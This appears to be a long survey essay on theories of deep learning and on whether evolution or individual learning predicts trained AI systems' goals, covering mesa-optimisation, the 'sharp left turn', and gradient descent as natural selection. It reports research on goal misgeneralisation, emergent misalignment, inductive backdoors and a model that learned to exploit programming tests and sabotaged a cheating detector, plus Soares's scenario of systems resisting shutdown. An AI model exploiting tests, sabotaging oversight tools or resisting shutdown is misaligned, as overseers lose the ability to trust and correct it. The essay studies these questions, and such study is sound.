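This is better evidence for a mechanics of learning than the scaling laws are, because theorists calculated the exponent instead of fitting it to results. But the calculation applies to infinitely wide networks and doesn't explain why transfer works so well at ordinary widths. Later studies partly explain this by showing that a few quantities converge quickly as width increases. The result also concerns how to train a network efficiently and doesn't predict what the network will learn.

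### Why a theory might be simple

In *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?*, the physicist Daniel Roberts (2021) gives a general reason to expect more successes like these, which might otherwise seem like luck. He thinks physics is simple because its laws are *sparse*, meaning that a few constants determine the results of a vast number of experiments.

If every possible group of atoms in a set of twenty magnetic atoms could interact with its own strength, a physicist would have to measure about a million constants, or roughly $2^{20}$. If only pairs interact, there are 190 constants. If the atoms form a ring and each affects only its neighbours, there are 20. If the strength is also the same everywhere on the ring, there is one. For $N$ atoms, these restrictions reduce the number of constants from about $2^N$ to a power of $N$, then to a multiple of $N$, and finally to a number that doesn't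 grow with $N$. Without such restrictions, a theory would be little more than a list of every experiment and its outcome.

Roberts thinks that networks must have some comparable structure. Averaged over every logically possible task, no learning method beats guessing, so a method that succeeds on real tasks must exploit something special about them. He concedes that the weights are the wrong place to look for it. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, which take up about 700 gigabytes, and there is no better way to predict its output from them than to run the model.

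He therefore changes the variables. Instead of following one network's weights, he considers many networks with random weights and asks how their outputs on different examples are correlated. This description can be much shorter for a network with infinitely many weights than for a small one. With a thousand examples, a completely general description would need about $2^{1000}$ numbers, but for infinitely wide networks the roughly half a million correlations between pairs of examples are enough.

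The version of the limit that Roberts studied is too simple, because the features never change. He restores feature learning by adding corrections for finite width, whose importance depends on the ratio of the network's depth to its width. The first correction involves groups of four examples, so it requires tens of billions of numbers for the thousand examples, still far fewer than $2^{1000}$. Simon and colleagues describe another solution, in which the network's output is scaled down more strongly as width increases, so that even infinitely wide networks can learn features.

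Many theorists treat real networks as rough approximations to infinite ones, as a weather model approximates continuous air with a grid. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis. Nobody has proved it or stated it precisely, but Simon and colleagues say that a general benefit of finite size that can't be had in any other way would refute it. Roberts's argument is also limited because it describes the statistics of many possible networks, while a user or regulator usually wants to know about a particular one.

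Ganguli gives an example of how physics can provide insight without following individual weights. He argues that gradient descent, which moves downhill, is unlikely to get stuck in a high valley, because at the bottom of a valley the loss must rise in every direction. If each direction had an independent, even chance of sloping upwards, ten directions would all do so once in 1,024 cases, and a billion practically never would. Most level places would therefore be *saddle points*, which still have a way down. Real directions are not independent, and Ganguli offers the argument as an intuition. It suggests that training may be easier to understand in some respects with a billion weights than with ten.

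### The case that no compact theory will come

Wolfram studied much smaller systems and reached the opposite conclusion. He began with *cellular automata*, rows of cells that change colour step by step according to a rule about their neighbours. In what he calls a rule array, each cell can follow either of two rules at each step, and these choices take the place of a network's weights. To train an array, he changed one choice at random and kept the change unless it made the result worse.

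One of his goals was a pattern that starts from a single cell and dies out after exactly 50 steps. The procedure succeeded easily, and different runs found different solutions. He could identify no mechanism in most of them. A person can solve the problem by putting one copy of the second rule in the right place, but random changes usually produce a more complicated solution. Another array learned to approximate a simple numerical function after 50,000 attempted changes, again without any visible plan.

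Wolfram concludes that training picks out complicated processes that happen to give the right answer, rather than building mechanisms. He compares this to building a dry-stone wall from whatever stones are lying about, where the only explanation for the wall's pattern is which stones were available. He expects most of these processes to be irreducible, with no shortcut to the result, so he thinks that forcing a system to be understandable would also make it less capable.

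Wolfram's experiments show that trial and error can produce working systems that are hard to explain, and can miss a simpler solution, but they don't show that large networks are like this. He mostly infers irreducibility from how a process looks and from his earlier work on similar systems, and a process can look complicated without being irreducible. His goals were also rather arbitrary. Lasting for exactly 50 steps is a goal that doesn't favor reusable parts, whereas pictures are full of edges and curves, and networks trained on pictures develop detectors for them. Researchers have also found an identifiable method, which represents numbers by waves, in small networks trained on arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock.

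Irreducible details can also coexist with simple laws, as the ideal gas law shows. Ganguli borrows a standard from the physicist Richard Feynman, who thought people understand a system when they can say something about how its equations will turn out without solving them. Someone who could predict a fluid's flow only by simulating it would not understand it by this standard. Physicists can do more than simulate, because they have exact solutions for special cases and a series of approximations for the rest, each trading accuracy for simplicity. Ganguli expects understanding of AI to take the same form.

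Wolfram allows for some simple laws of this kind, and mentions the smooth training curves of large networks. But he doubts whether such regularities reveal anything about how a network processes information. He compares them to an EEG, a recording of the brain's overall electrical activity from the scalp, which can be regular without revealing what the person is thinking. This objection is much harder for learning mechanics to answer than irreducibility, because the field's successes so far concern overall loss and training efficiency.

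### Averages and rare failures

The same doubt arises in practical work on AI safety. *Interpretability through two lenses*, an essay posted in August 2025, argues that interpretability has followed biology too closely. To find features, researchers attach additional networks to a model and obtain millions of candidates, which they then have to interpret. The features can also combine into an astronomical number of circuits. The essay acknowledges that this work has located bugs and lets engineers adjust a model's behaviour, but it recommends also looking for general principles, ideally a second law of thermodynamics for language models.

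A reader replied in the comments that the averages physicists like may miss what matters for safety. If a one-sentence rhyme can make a model ignore its safeguards, an account that averages over millions of weights will overlook it. The reader expected alignment failures to be narrow exploits and odd correlations, at the same fine scale as the messy features that the essay's approach was meant to avoid. People also intervene on models locally, by adjusting a reward or steering a particular response, so a variable is useful only if someone can change it easily and predict the result.

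If a hypothetical model answers 100 million requests a day and one answer in a million is dangerous, it gives 100 dangerous answers a day. Removing all of them would change its average performance by about one part in a million, far too little to notice on a loss curve. The same problem can arise with behavior that is less rare. According to The Gradient, two image models with the same accuracy can differ in how they handle unfamiliar pictures or deliberate attempts to fool them.

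The essay's author replied that the second law was meant only as an example of a principle that guides research without being precise, like the impossibility of perpetual motion. That is a fair defence of looking for principles, but it doesn't answer the objection about rare failures. A better answer is that physics deals with more than averages. The same reader pointed out that it covers phase transitions, in which a small change in conditions has an abrupt effect, and engineers have mathematics for rare floods and structural failures. A physics of learning could in principle predict how often a network fails badly, but the laws that Simon and colleagues describe mostly don't. They say the field aims for accurate predictions of average cases rather than guarantees about the worst ones.

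### Replies to the sceptics

Simon and colleagues answer five objections, but irreducibility is not among them. One objection is that decades of work should have produced a theory by now. They reply that deep learning succeeded only recently and has given theorists new phenomena to explain, some of which appeared only with the largest models. They add that more researchers have joined from other sciences, and that major sciences have usually taken several decades to develop. These points explain why the lack of a theory so far is weak evidence against there being one, but they aren't evidence that one exists.

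Another objection is that theorists understand only toy systems, while the systems people care about are enormous. The reply is that useful theories can be local. For example, the rule for transferring learning rates helps engineers train large models even though nobody has a theory of the whole model. This is the paper's best reply, because engineers already use the results, but it supports a narrower claim than the title makes. *Quick Paper Review*, an online response to the paper, similarly observes that learning mechanics is less a theory of deep learning as a whole than a theory of some important aspects of it.

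Some critics say that a model's behaviour is what matters, and that a theory of weights is too detailed to capture it. Simon and colleagues accept that behaviour matters and propose three levels of study. Learning mechanics would be the physics of deep learning, interpretability its biology, and research on a model's abilities, personality and goals its psychology.

Others think researchers need a theory of data instead, since a network's structure largely reflects what it was trained on. The paper answers that researchers need both, and it treats the structure of natural data as one of the main open problems. This is a large concession, because while a theory of planetary motion needs only a few facts about each planet, a full theory of a language model might need to include much of the structure of human language.

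Finally, AI systems might work out the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues think it more likely that people will make the breakthroughs with AI's help. They also think that human oversight will require a theory people can follow. The theory of training cannot settle the first claim, which is a forecast about AI research. The claim about oversight holds whether people or AI systems discover the theory, provided that people can check it.

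### Where the two views conflict

Much of the apparent disagreement disappears once the levels are separated. Nobody can write down a useful formula for telling dogs from cats by their pixels, which is why people train networks to do it. Simon and colleagues therefore expect learning mechanics alone to explain little about meaning, but they hope it will give interpretability firmer foundations. Researchers often assume, for instance, that a feature corresponds to a direction in the network's activity and that only a few features matter for any one input. A theory of training could show when those assumptions hold. In return, researchers who examine individual networks find phenomena for theorists to explain.

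Biologists like to say that nothing in biology makes sense except in the light of evolution. Simon and colleagues borrow this idea, hoping that the mechanisms inside networks will make sense in the light of a theory of training. Their "physics" would then explain what interpretability finds, much as the theory of natural selection explains anatomy. Biology also has plenty of mathematics, including power laws, so finding a scaling law doesn't prove that a subject belongs to physics. For example, an animal's resting energy use rises roughly as the three-quarters power of its body mass, from mice to elephants, and biologists still argue about why.

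Olah had already written in 2021 that analogies with physics encourage researchers to zoom out, and he counted scaling laws among the exciting connections between the two fields. His view on this is compatible with the theorists', but he and they expect different things from mathematics. His thread warned newcomers against looking for elegance in proofs, whereas Simon and colleagues want a theory that derives the important regularities from the training rule. The theorists disagree more sharply with Wolfram, who expects no such theory.

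The dispute with Olah depends partly on how much chance affects what a network learns. Physics and biology both help explain animals, because physics limits what a body can do, while ancestry and accident help determine which bodies exist. If networks trained from different random starts reliably develop the same circuits, theorists can hope to derive those circuits from the data and the architecture. If the circuits vary, theorists may still predict the loss, but someone will have to examine each network to find out how it reaches that loss. Different networks often develop similar representations, but Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the degree of similarity depends heavily on the measure used.

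## Evolution or individual learning: which precedent predicts what trained systems will want and do?

Learning mechanics can forecast a network's average loss, but not how the network will behave on a long task with little supervision. People who try to forecast that behavior have mostly relied on precedents. Some use natural selection, which produced humans, and others use the way a single person or animal learns. The two precedents have led to very different expectations about whether AI systems will pursue what their developers trained them to pursue. In this debate, a system's "goals" are whatever inside it determines which actions it chooses, and the word implies nothing about feelings.

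### The argument from human goals

The argument from evolution has five steps:

1. Natural selection favours genes by a single standard, fitness. The usual version is *inclusive genetic fitness*, which also counts the help that an individual gives to relatives who share its genes.
2. In humans, selection produced brains that choose actions by pursuing goals.
3. Those goals include food, sex, friendship and status. They promoted fitness where humans evolved, but none of them is fitness, and people still pursue them when the two come apart, as when they use contraception.
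4. Training also keeps whatever scores well, and nobody specifies the goals inside the result.
5. Training may therefore produce a system with a goal other than the one its developers trained for, and the difference may stay hidden until circumstances change.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave this argument its usual vocabulary. It defines an optimiser as something that searches through possible actions or plans for ones that do well by a standard it represents internally. A bottle cap keeps water in, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Gradient descent is an optimiser, and if it produces a network that is also an optimiser, that network is called a *mesa-optimiser* (from a Greek word for "below"). In the same sense, human brains are mesa-optimisers produced by natural selection.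 Most organisms are not optimisers. A plant, for example, responds to light without comparing plans.

In symbols, let $\theta$ be the weights and $\pi_\theta$ the behaviour they produce. Let $O_{\text{base}}$ be the developers' objective and $O_{\text{mesa}}$ the network's own:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta} \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big), \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big)$$

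Training selects weights by how well the resulting behaviour scores, while the network selects its behaviour by its own objective, $O_{\text{mesa}}$. That objective doesn't appear in the first equation, so training can't distinguish between two internal objectives that lead to the same behaviour.

Suppose an agent in a maze earns a reward for reaching a door, and every door in training is red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things will earn the same reward. They behave differently only in a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors.

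Hubinger and colleagues also explain why selection would favour stand-ins for fitness. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. Avoiding pain takes much less computation. Early humans also had no way to perceive genes, so caring about them directly would have required an innate concept of DNA. This second reason applies less to language models, whose training data includes a great deal about how developers train models and what those developers want.

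In a footnote, the paper describes the comparison as an evocative analogy that would not survive intense scrutiny, though to some extent also an existence proof. One case is enough to prove that such a mismatch can happen, but not to estimate how often it will.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, draw a stronger conclusion. In an early essay on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky wrote that creatures that cared purely about genetic fitness would have sex only to reproduce, and would eat because they had reasoned that reproduction requires food. Humans are nothing like this. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the same history as a warning about AI. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* puts it under the heading "You Don't Get What You Train For". On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares used the example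 of a taste for sweet and fatty food, which led people to eat well until they invented Oreos and Doritos. A small difference between what people pursued and what helped them became a large one when technology improved.

*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states the fourth step, comparing the developers of modern AI to natural selection rather than to an engineer who designs a machine from first principles. The developers push a system until it behaves as they want, without knowing which internal structures produce the behaviour.

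Soares separates two claims in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022). The first is that people regularly trade fitness off against other things, which is hard to deny and which the human case supports directly. The second is that a future in which AI valued goodness only as much as humans value fitness would not be particularly good. This claim also depends on how close a match developers can achieve, and we can't measure that from evolution.

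### Did natural selection have a target?

Some critics deny that genetic fitness is the target of selection. Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, argues that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait. On this view, selection favoured particular traits, such as a liking for sweet food, and people still have them. If training resembles evolution, Sotala argues, AI systems are more likely to do what training selected them for.

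This is sound biology, but it doesn't remove the worry. Developers who reward helpful answers strengthen whatever disposition produced those answers, and they may not know what it will lead the system to do in new situations. People's liking for sweetness, for example, hasn't changed, and it now leads them to overeat biscuits.

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Cannell (2023) accepts fitness as the standard and replies that humans did very well by it. There are about eight billion people and fewer than half a million wild chimpanzees. If intelligence often led species to stop reproducing, he would expect to find the ruins of cities left by clever animals that died out.

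As far as anyone knows, only one species has ever built cities, so the evidence is a single case that isn't over yet. Humans also look less successful in recent decades. Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, observes that most countries have fallen well below the 2.1 births per woman needed to keep their populations steady. He adds that people who explicitly wanted maximum fitness would offer their life savings for the chance to be a sperm donor. Whether humans count as a success therefore depends on whether they are judged by past population numbers or present motives. AI developers would usually care about motives, because a widely used system could still have the wrong ones.

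### The sharp left turn

*A central AI alignment problem* (Soares, 2022) makes a separate argument about abilities. It predicts a "sharp left turn", when an AI system begins to work very well in domains far from its training. The precedent is again human evolution, in which abilities rose abruptly after natural selection had worked on animals for hundreds of millions of years. With machines, people now far exceed every other animal in airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity. They reached the moon without being selected for rocket engineering, because abilities that evolved for other purposes extended to it.

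Soares adds a second claim, that a system's good behaviour will not extend as far as its abilities do. In a passage that Byrnes quotes, Yudkowsky argued that experience corrects false beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions, but nothing similar corrects a goal that produces the right behaviour throughout training and the wrong behaviour elsewhere. He added that there are many such goals, whereas there is roughly one correct account of how the world works.

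Soares illustrates this with an imagined company that trains its systems in video games. The systems learn to follow instructions, to let certain characters remove them from a game, and to answer moral questions well. When their abilities then improve sharply, they keep their good reasoning habits, which help with any task, but not their willingness to be switched off, because staying on helps with almost any goal.

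He isn't describing a system that rewrites itself. Humans can't redesign their own brains, and they still left the other animals behind.

One can accept either half of this without the other, since abilities might jump while goals stay intact, or goals might go wrong slowly without a jump in abilities. The argument from human goals depends only on the mismatch, while the forecast of a sharp left turn also requires an explanation of why human abilities rose so suddenly.

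### Pope's case for individual learning

Pope (2023) proposes such an explanation in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, and he thinks it doesn't apply to AI. In most species, most of what each generation learns is lost when it dies, and only small genetic changes persist. Humans got around this by passing on knowledge through culture.

Pope estimates the difference by assuming, conservatively, that a brain makes two updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years:

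$$2 \times 60 \times 60 \times 24 \times 365 \times 20 \approx 1.26 \text{ billion updates}$$

Selection makes one update in that time. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn enters the shared culture, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as the genes. The calculation treats one brain update as equal to one generation of selection, so it gives only a rough sense of scale. On this account, brains had been improving steadily, and abilities rose sharply because what people learned was no longer being lost.

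Developers don't waste learning in this way. They apply gradient descent directly to the network that people will use, and they keep the result. To repeat the human jump by the same mechanism, Pope says, a developer would have to do three things:

- deliberately build an inner learning process whose own objective makes no mention of human values
- give it about a billion times as much optimisation as the outer process
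- let it run without supervision.

He thinks no sensible developer would, partly because it's a poor use of computing power. In one method for training networks to learn quickly, the inner learning process used 10 to 40 times as much computation as the outer one. Researchers later removed almost all of the inner computation and got about the same performance.

Pope also argues that contraception doesn't show that one trained system will change its behaviour when its surroundings change. Every human brain learns afresh from its own experience, so a hunter-gatherer and an office worker are products of different training runs on different data, and it's unsurprising that they want different things. The usual argument instead treats humans as a single system that evolution "trained" in the ancestral environment and then "deployed" in the modern one.

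He concludes that learning within one lifetime is the better guide, though he says in a footnote that it isn't very informative either, and is better only because evolution is such a poor guide. He doesn't rule out rapid progress, since AI systems might speed up AI research or collect new data to improve themselves. But he expects both to be less abrupt than the rise of culture and easier to test in advance.

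The point about training runs is his best one, and it weakens the argument from human goals considerably. The argument still has some force, because people also change after their formative years. Someone who grew up without slot machines can become addicted to them at fifty. This is an example of a learned system encountering something new, although the person's brain, unlike most language models in use, is still learning.

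### Why a closer match may not be reassuring

Byrnes, a neuroscience and AI safety researcher, agrees with Pope about which processes correspond. He compares the genome to the code that engineers write for training and running a model, and an animal's learning to the training itself. Evolution then corresponds at most to an automated search over a few settings. Answering CuriousApe11's *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), he attributed part of the disagreement to an older dispute about how much within-lifetime learning shapes people. Some psychologists, such as Steven Pinker, give it a smaller role, and Byrnes thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are closer to them. The natural precedent is evolution if the genes specify human desires fairly directly, and individual learning if they specify a learning process and its rewards.

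Byrnes nonetheless worries about a sharp left turn. To show why, he replaces evolution with a fictional designer called Ev, who creates humans 100,000 years ago and wants each to have high genetic fitness. She gives them a powerful ability to learn and some sensible rewards, so injuries hurt and sugar tastes good. After testing them in Africa, she leaves and returns in 2025.

Ev finds people eating ice cream, exploring imaginary worlds indoors, and taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. She designed the rewards herself and tested the result, so Pope's objection to natural selection as a precedent doesn't apply to her. She is still surprised, because the people changed their environment beyond anything in the test.

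Byrnes thinks this requires the creatures to generate ideas, select the good ones, and keep building on them. Pope's account is mostly about how humans transmit ideas, but Byrnes argues that selection matters as much, and that people can often tell whether an idea makes sense without running an experiment. Mathematicians built their subject that way long before computers could check proofs. When he wrote, Byrnes thought publicly available AI models could not do all three, mainly because they could not revise their permanent knowledge after finding a mistake.

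Byrnes invented the story, including Ev's surprise, so it illustrates his point but isn't evidence for it. It does describe a failure that Pope's argument leaves open, in which a developer chooses every reward and trains the final system directly, but still doesn't foresee what that system will pursue once it can create options that no test contained.

Ev also did not try to supervise anyone for 100,000 years. Byrnes grants that developers can watch their systems and intervene, which he calls a bigger deal than better testing beforehand. Some critics therefore prefer a third precedent, selective breeding. People bred dogs over thousands of years, checked the results in each generation, and mostly got friendly animals. This precedent supports optimism about systems that people can understand and correct. It is less useful for systems more capable than their developers, because dogs have never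 been in a position to mislead their breeders.

### Buckman's opposite match

Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, instead compares gradient descent to evolution and *in-context learning* to human learning. In-context learning is the ability to learn from a prompt, which Olah noted in GPT-3.

He bases this on three differences between how language models and people learn. A language model needs far more text than a person ever reads. Training it on one skill can ruin another, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting, while people's skills fade slowly. Its training and use are separate phases, whereas a person learns and acts at the same time. These differences are puzzling if gradient descent is like a person's learning, but they are roughly what one would expect if it is like evolution, which was also slow, needed vast amounts of experience, and removed abilities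 our ancestors had stopped using.

Buckman himself points out, as a counter-example, that a model at the start of a conversation is far more capable than a newborn baby, so its weights may hold more than a genome does.

Buckman and Pope are answering different questions. Buckman's match fits the speed of learning and the resources it takes. Pope's fits what the process adjusts, since gradient descent sets the network's connections directly, while evolution sets only the genes that help to build a brain. Which match better predicts a model's goals depends on which process forms them. If training fixes the goals and the prompt only supplies a task, Pope's match is more useful. If a model working alone for days can arrive at new aims from its own notes, then some of its goals form after training, as some of a person's form after birth, and Buckman's match becomes more useful.

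Reinforcement learning on long reasoning has moved practice a little in Buckman's direction, since a model may now write many thousands of words between updates to its weights. The ratio is still far from a billion to one, and developers don't discard everything the model learned after each update. Charlie Steiner likewise suggested, in the discussion CuriousApe11 started, that evolution could become the better comparison if future systems do a lot of learning how to learn.

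### What a precedent has to prove

Pope argues in his essay that once people understand why human abilities jumped, and know that the cause is absent from AI, they should stop citing evolution in forecasts of AI progress, even as an illustration. Critics replied that this standard of evidence would eliminate most reference classes. Seymour Fox could probably have explained why each curriculum team he remembered had run late. Those reasons might not have applied to Kahneman's team, but the earlier teams' record was still a better guide than the team's own guess.

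They also asked what people would have concluded from a different history. Suppose that civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years, and that humans consciously tried to maximise their fitness. Optimists would surely have cited this as good news about AI. If so, the actual history must be at least slightly bad news, because of a rule of probability. For a hypothesis $H$ and an observation $E$,

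$$P(H) = P(E)\,P(H \mid E) + P(\text{not } E)\,P(H \mid \text{not } E)$$

Suppose we start with a 50 per cent probability that AI goals will diverge from training as human goals did from fitness. The reassuring history, in which human goals stayed in line with fitness, would have lowered that probability to 30 per cent. If the two histories had seemed equally likely beforehand, the real one should raise it to 70 per cent. If the reassuring history had seemed only 10 per cent likely, the real one should raise it to about 52 per cent. The critics are right that evolution provides some evidence, but under this rule the evidence can be very weak.

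Pope can answer that knowing what caused an outcome changes how much we can infer from it about other cases. When a ship destroys a bridge, engineers learn almost nothing about bridges over dry valleys. This answer is only as good as his explanation of the human case, which other critics think is doubtful.

Animals pass on much more than genes. Young animals learn by imitation, mothers influence their offspring through hormones and microbes, and beavers leave dams behind. In parts of a monkey's brain, about 10 per cent of neurons respond both when the monkey makes a movement and when it sees another monkey make it, which may help it imitate others. If inheriting knowledge is so valuable and the means are so widespread, it is odd that it took so long for any species to accumulate much knowledge across generations.

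Another possible explanation is that culture worked as a second evolutionary process, which began when ideas started to spread faster than they died out, and which then led to fire, symbols and the division of labour. The crucial step may even have been one lucky invention, made when our ancestors already had ample capacity to pass it on. Studying living people does little to settle which explanation is right, because thousands of generations of life with culture have changed human genes. A trait that distinguishes people today may be a result of culture rather than what started it, just as a chihuahua's loyalty may not be what first set its wolf ancestors apart.

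A reader defended Pope by pointing out that these animal channels are much weaker than speech. A beaver inherits a dam, but not improvements in dam-building that it can build on. Pope's claim holds in this narrower form, but it no longer fully explains the jump because it leaves open why cumulative improvement began when it did. In a comment on Pope's essay, another reader noted that there were at least two jumps. The first was the appearance of modern human behaviour. Much later, farming societies became vastly more capable than other human groups, even though those groups had the same brains and already had culture.

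If nobody knows what caused the human jump, Pope can't be sure that AI lacks the cause, nor can Soares be sure that AI has it.

### Experiments on what training generalises to

Researchers can also test a trained system in a new setting. Langosco and colleagues turned the red-door example into a real experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained an agent on a platform game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. It still avoided obstacles skillfully but pursued the wrong goal. Placing the coin elsewhere in a small share of the training levels largely solved the problem.

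Hubinger and colleagues successfully predicted this kind of failure three years earlier. But the failure doesn't favour evolution over individual learning as a precedent, because a rat that had always found food at the end of a corridor would probably also run there if the food were moved.

More recent experiments with language models gave stranger results. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security hole the answer didn't mention. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, the retrained model gave harmful or anti-human answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model gave none. In the version that *Nature* published in January 2026, the rate reached about 50 per cent for the later GPT-4.1.

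The most informative result came from a control that kept the faulty code but changed the requests, so that the user asked for it to teach a security class. The model trained on this version gave almost no harmful answers. Both models had learned to write the same sort of code, so the apparent reason for writing it must have contributed to the difference.

Some of the same researchers found in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025) that harmless data can have similar effects. They trained GPT-4.1 to give nineteenth-century names for about 200 species of birds. It then answered about 60 per cent of unrelated questions as though it were living in the nineteenth century, for example by naming the telegraph as a recent invention. In another test, they trained a model on the good aims of the robot in the second *Terminator* film. When they told it that the year was 1984,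 the setting of the first film, it adopted the murderous aims of the earlier robot, which had never appeared in its training.

Both experiments used small, artificial sets of examples. *Natural Emergent Misalignment* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) came closer to ordinary practice. The researchers gave a model documents about ways of cheating on programming tests, then rewarded it for passing tests in environments that Anthropic had used for real training. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways that no one had rewarded. When the researchers asked it for a tool to detect this sort of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of attempts.

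Standard safety training on conversations made the model behave well in conversations but not when it worked as an agent. Telling the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable was simpler and more effective. It reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75 to 90 per cent, though the model still exploited the tests almost every time.

### Prediction and hindsight

Each precedent fits some of these results. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce strange by-products, and a model that turns hostile after learning to write bad code is an example. The conversational safety training also failed to carry over to new work, much as Soares would expect. But whether training on faulty code did harm depended on why the user seemed to want the code. Natural selection has no counterpart to this, because a mutation has the same consequences whatever anyone says about it.

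People are familiar with that effect from childhood. Playing a liar in a school play doesn't usually make a child dishonest, but learning that lying works might. Individual learning therefore fits the results better, at least in hindsight, though it didn't lead anyone to expect them. Pope's rule was that training a model to act a certain way in certain circumstances mainly makes it act similarly in similar circumstances. Bird names and telegraphs are not similar in any obvious way, although he did allow for less predictable indirect effects. *Emergent Misalignment* reports a survey, conducted before publication, in which other researchers rated how surprising various possible results would be. They rated the real ones as highly surprising.

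A better explanation comes from pre-training, which has no equivalent in animals. In pre-training, a language model learns to imitate many kinds of writer, and a small amount of further training can shift it towards one of them. Someone who hides flaws in code is probably malicious, someone who uses old bird names probably lived long ago, and someone who follows instructions to exploit a test is probably neither. This explanation was also mostly developed after the first results, but it makes predictions that the precedents don't, and the later experiments used it.

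A participant in *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* argued that even a little knowledge of deep learning makes the analogy with evolution redundant, and that anyone who still wants an analogy should choose the brain. Research on brains had suggested convolutional networks and other designs before engineers built them, and he knew of no similar example from evolution. This record shows that brains are a good source of designs, but it has less bearing on goals, where neither precedent has predicted much in detail.

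Trained networks are another reference class, with far more members. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between invented characters, the optimistic Simplicia points out that engineers routinely train networks for very specific tasks and get what they trained for. The experiments qualify this claim but don't refute it. The coin-seeking agent improved once its training was more varied, and the cheating model misbehaved much less after a change to its instructions, so developers could correct both failures once they had noticed them.

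None of this tests the sharp left turn. Byrnes says the transition he means hasn't happened yet, so observations of earlier systems can't settle how it will affect systems' goals. Soares said in 2022 that he wouldn't count good answers to moral questions as evidence against his view. He would reconsider if people gained a technical understanding of intelligence, or perhaps if systems passed certain levels of ability without a sharp turn, but he couldn't specify those levels and expected to recognise them only when he saw them. He called it inconvenient that, on his view, most of the available warning signs have already appeared, and that sceptics will therefore probably stay sceptical until it is too late. For the same reason, experiments that researchers can run now can't give his forecast much support.

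## Is gradient descent a form of natural selection?

The argument from human goals assumes at least that training and natural selection both keep whatever scores well. A stricter claim is that they follow the same mathematics, and in one simple case they do. A network that changes only by random mutation and keeps only the mutations that help moves, on average, in the direction gradient descent would take.

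### From random mutation to the gradient

We can start with any network and add a small random number to every weight at once. We draw each number from a normal distribution centred on zero with standard deviation $s$, so increases and decreases are equally likely. If the loss falls, we keep the new weights. Otherwise we go back to the old ones and try again.

Each mutation moves the network partly along the line of steepest descent and partly sideways. If $s$ is small enough, the loss near the network is close to a flat, tilted surface, so only the movement along the slope affects whether the loss falls. Call that movement $u$, with downhill counted as positive. It also follows a bell curve with standard deviation $s$. The rule keeps the mutations with a positive $u$ and cancels the rest, so the average downhill movement per trial, counting cancelled trials as zero, is

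$$\int_0^\infty u\,\frac{1}{s\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-u^2/2s^2}\,du = \frac{s}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.4\,s$$

The sideways movements average zero, because acceptance doesn't depend on them. The average move is therefore about $0.4s$ straight downhill, even though half the trials change nothing.

The two-weight network in the first section had slopes of −16 and −8, so gradient descent raised its first weight twice as fast as its second. With mutations of size 0.01, selection raises the first weight by an average of 0.0036 per trial and the second by 0.0018, which is the same ratio, without calculating any slopes. After a hundred trials, the network has moved about 0.4 downhill and has typically drifted about 0.07 sideways.

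Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved the general result for networks of any layout, adapting a method from the physics of particles. They also considered a more lenient rule, under which a mutation that raises the loss by $\Delta L$ survives with probability $e^{-\beta\Delta L}$. A larger $\beta$ makes the rule stricter. With time $t$ measured in trials, and averaging over many independent runs, the weights follow

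$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\frac{\beta s^2}{2}\nabla L \quad\text{(lenient)}, \qquad \frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\frac{s}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{\nabla L}{|\nabla L|} \quad\text{(strict)}$$

The lenient rule gives ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of $\beta s^2/2$. The strict rule moves in the same direction, but its speed doesn't depend on how steep the slope is. A single run follows the same course with random noise added.

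The theorem is exact only as the size of the mutations approaches zero. In practice, mutations must be small enough that the slope barely changes over the length of one, and under the lenient rule $\beta\Delta L$ must also be small. Whitelam and colleagues found the required size hard to predict but easy to determine by experiment, because below it the results stop changing once one rescales time.

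They tested the correspondence on a network with 90 weights that was learning a sine wave. The mutations were about 2.5 millionths in size, and ten million trials corresponded to a million equally small gradient steps. Individual runs scattered around the path of gradient descent, but the average of a thousand runs followed it closely, apart from some discrepancy in the largest weights. The match also held in a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 weights, where the average of a hundred runs had nearly the same weights as the network that gradient descent produced. Larger mutations broke the match, although the networks could still learn with them.

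This requires only one mutating network, not a population. But the close agreement appears in an average over many runs, and a living lineage has only one run.

### A matrix of learning rates

Biologists already had a gradient equation of their own. In 1979 the evolutionary biologist Russell Lande described how selection changes the averages of several traits at once:

$$\Delta\bar{z} = G\,\nabla \ln \bar{W}$$

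Here $\bar{z}$ lists the average value of each trait in the population, and $\bar{W}$ is mean fitness. The gradient gives how fast the logarithm of mean fitness would rise with an increase in each average. $G$ is the genetic covariance matrix. Its diagonal entries are the heritable variances of the traits, and its other entries measure how much pairs of traits vary together because they share genes.

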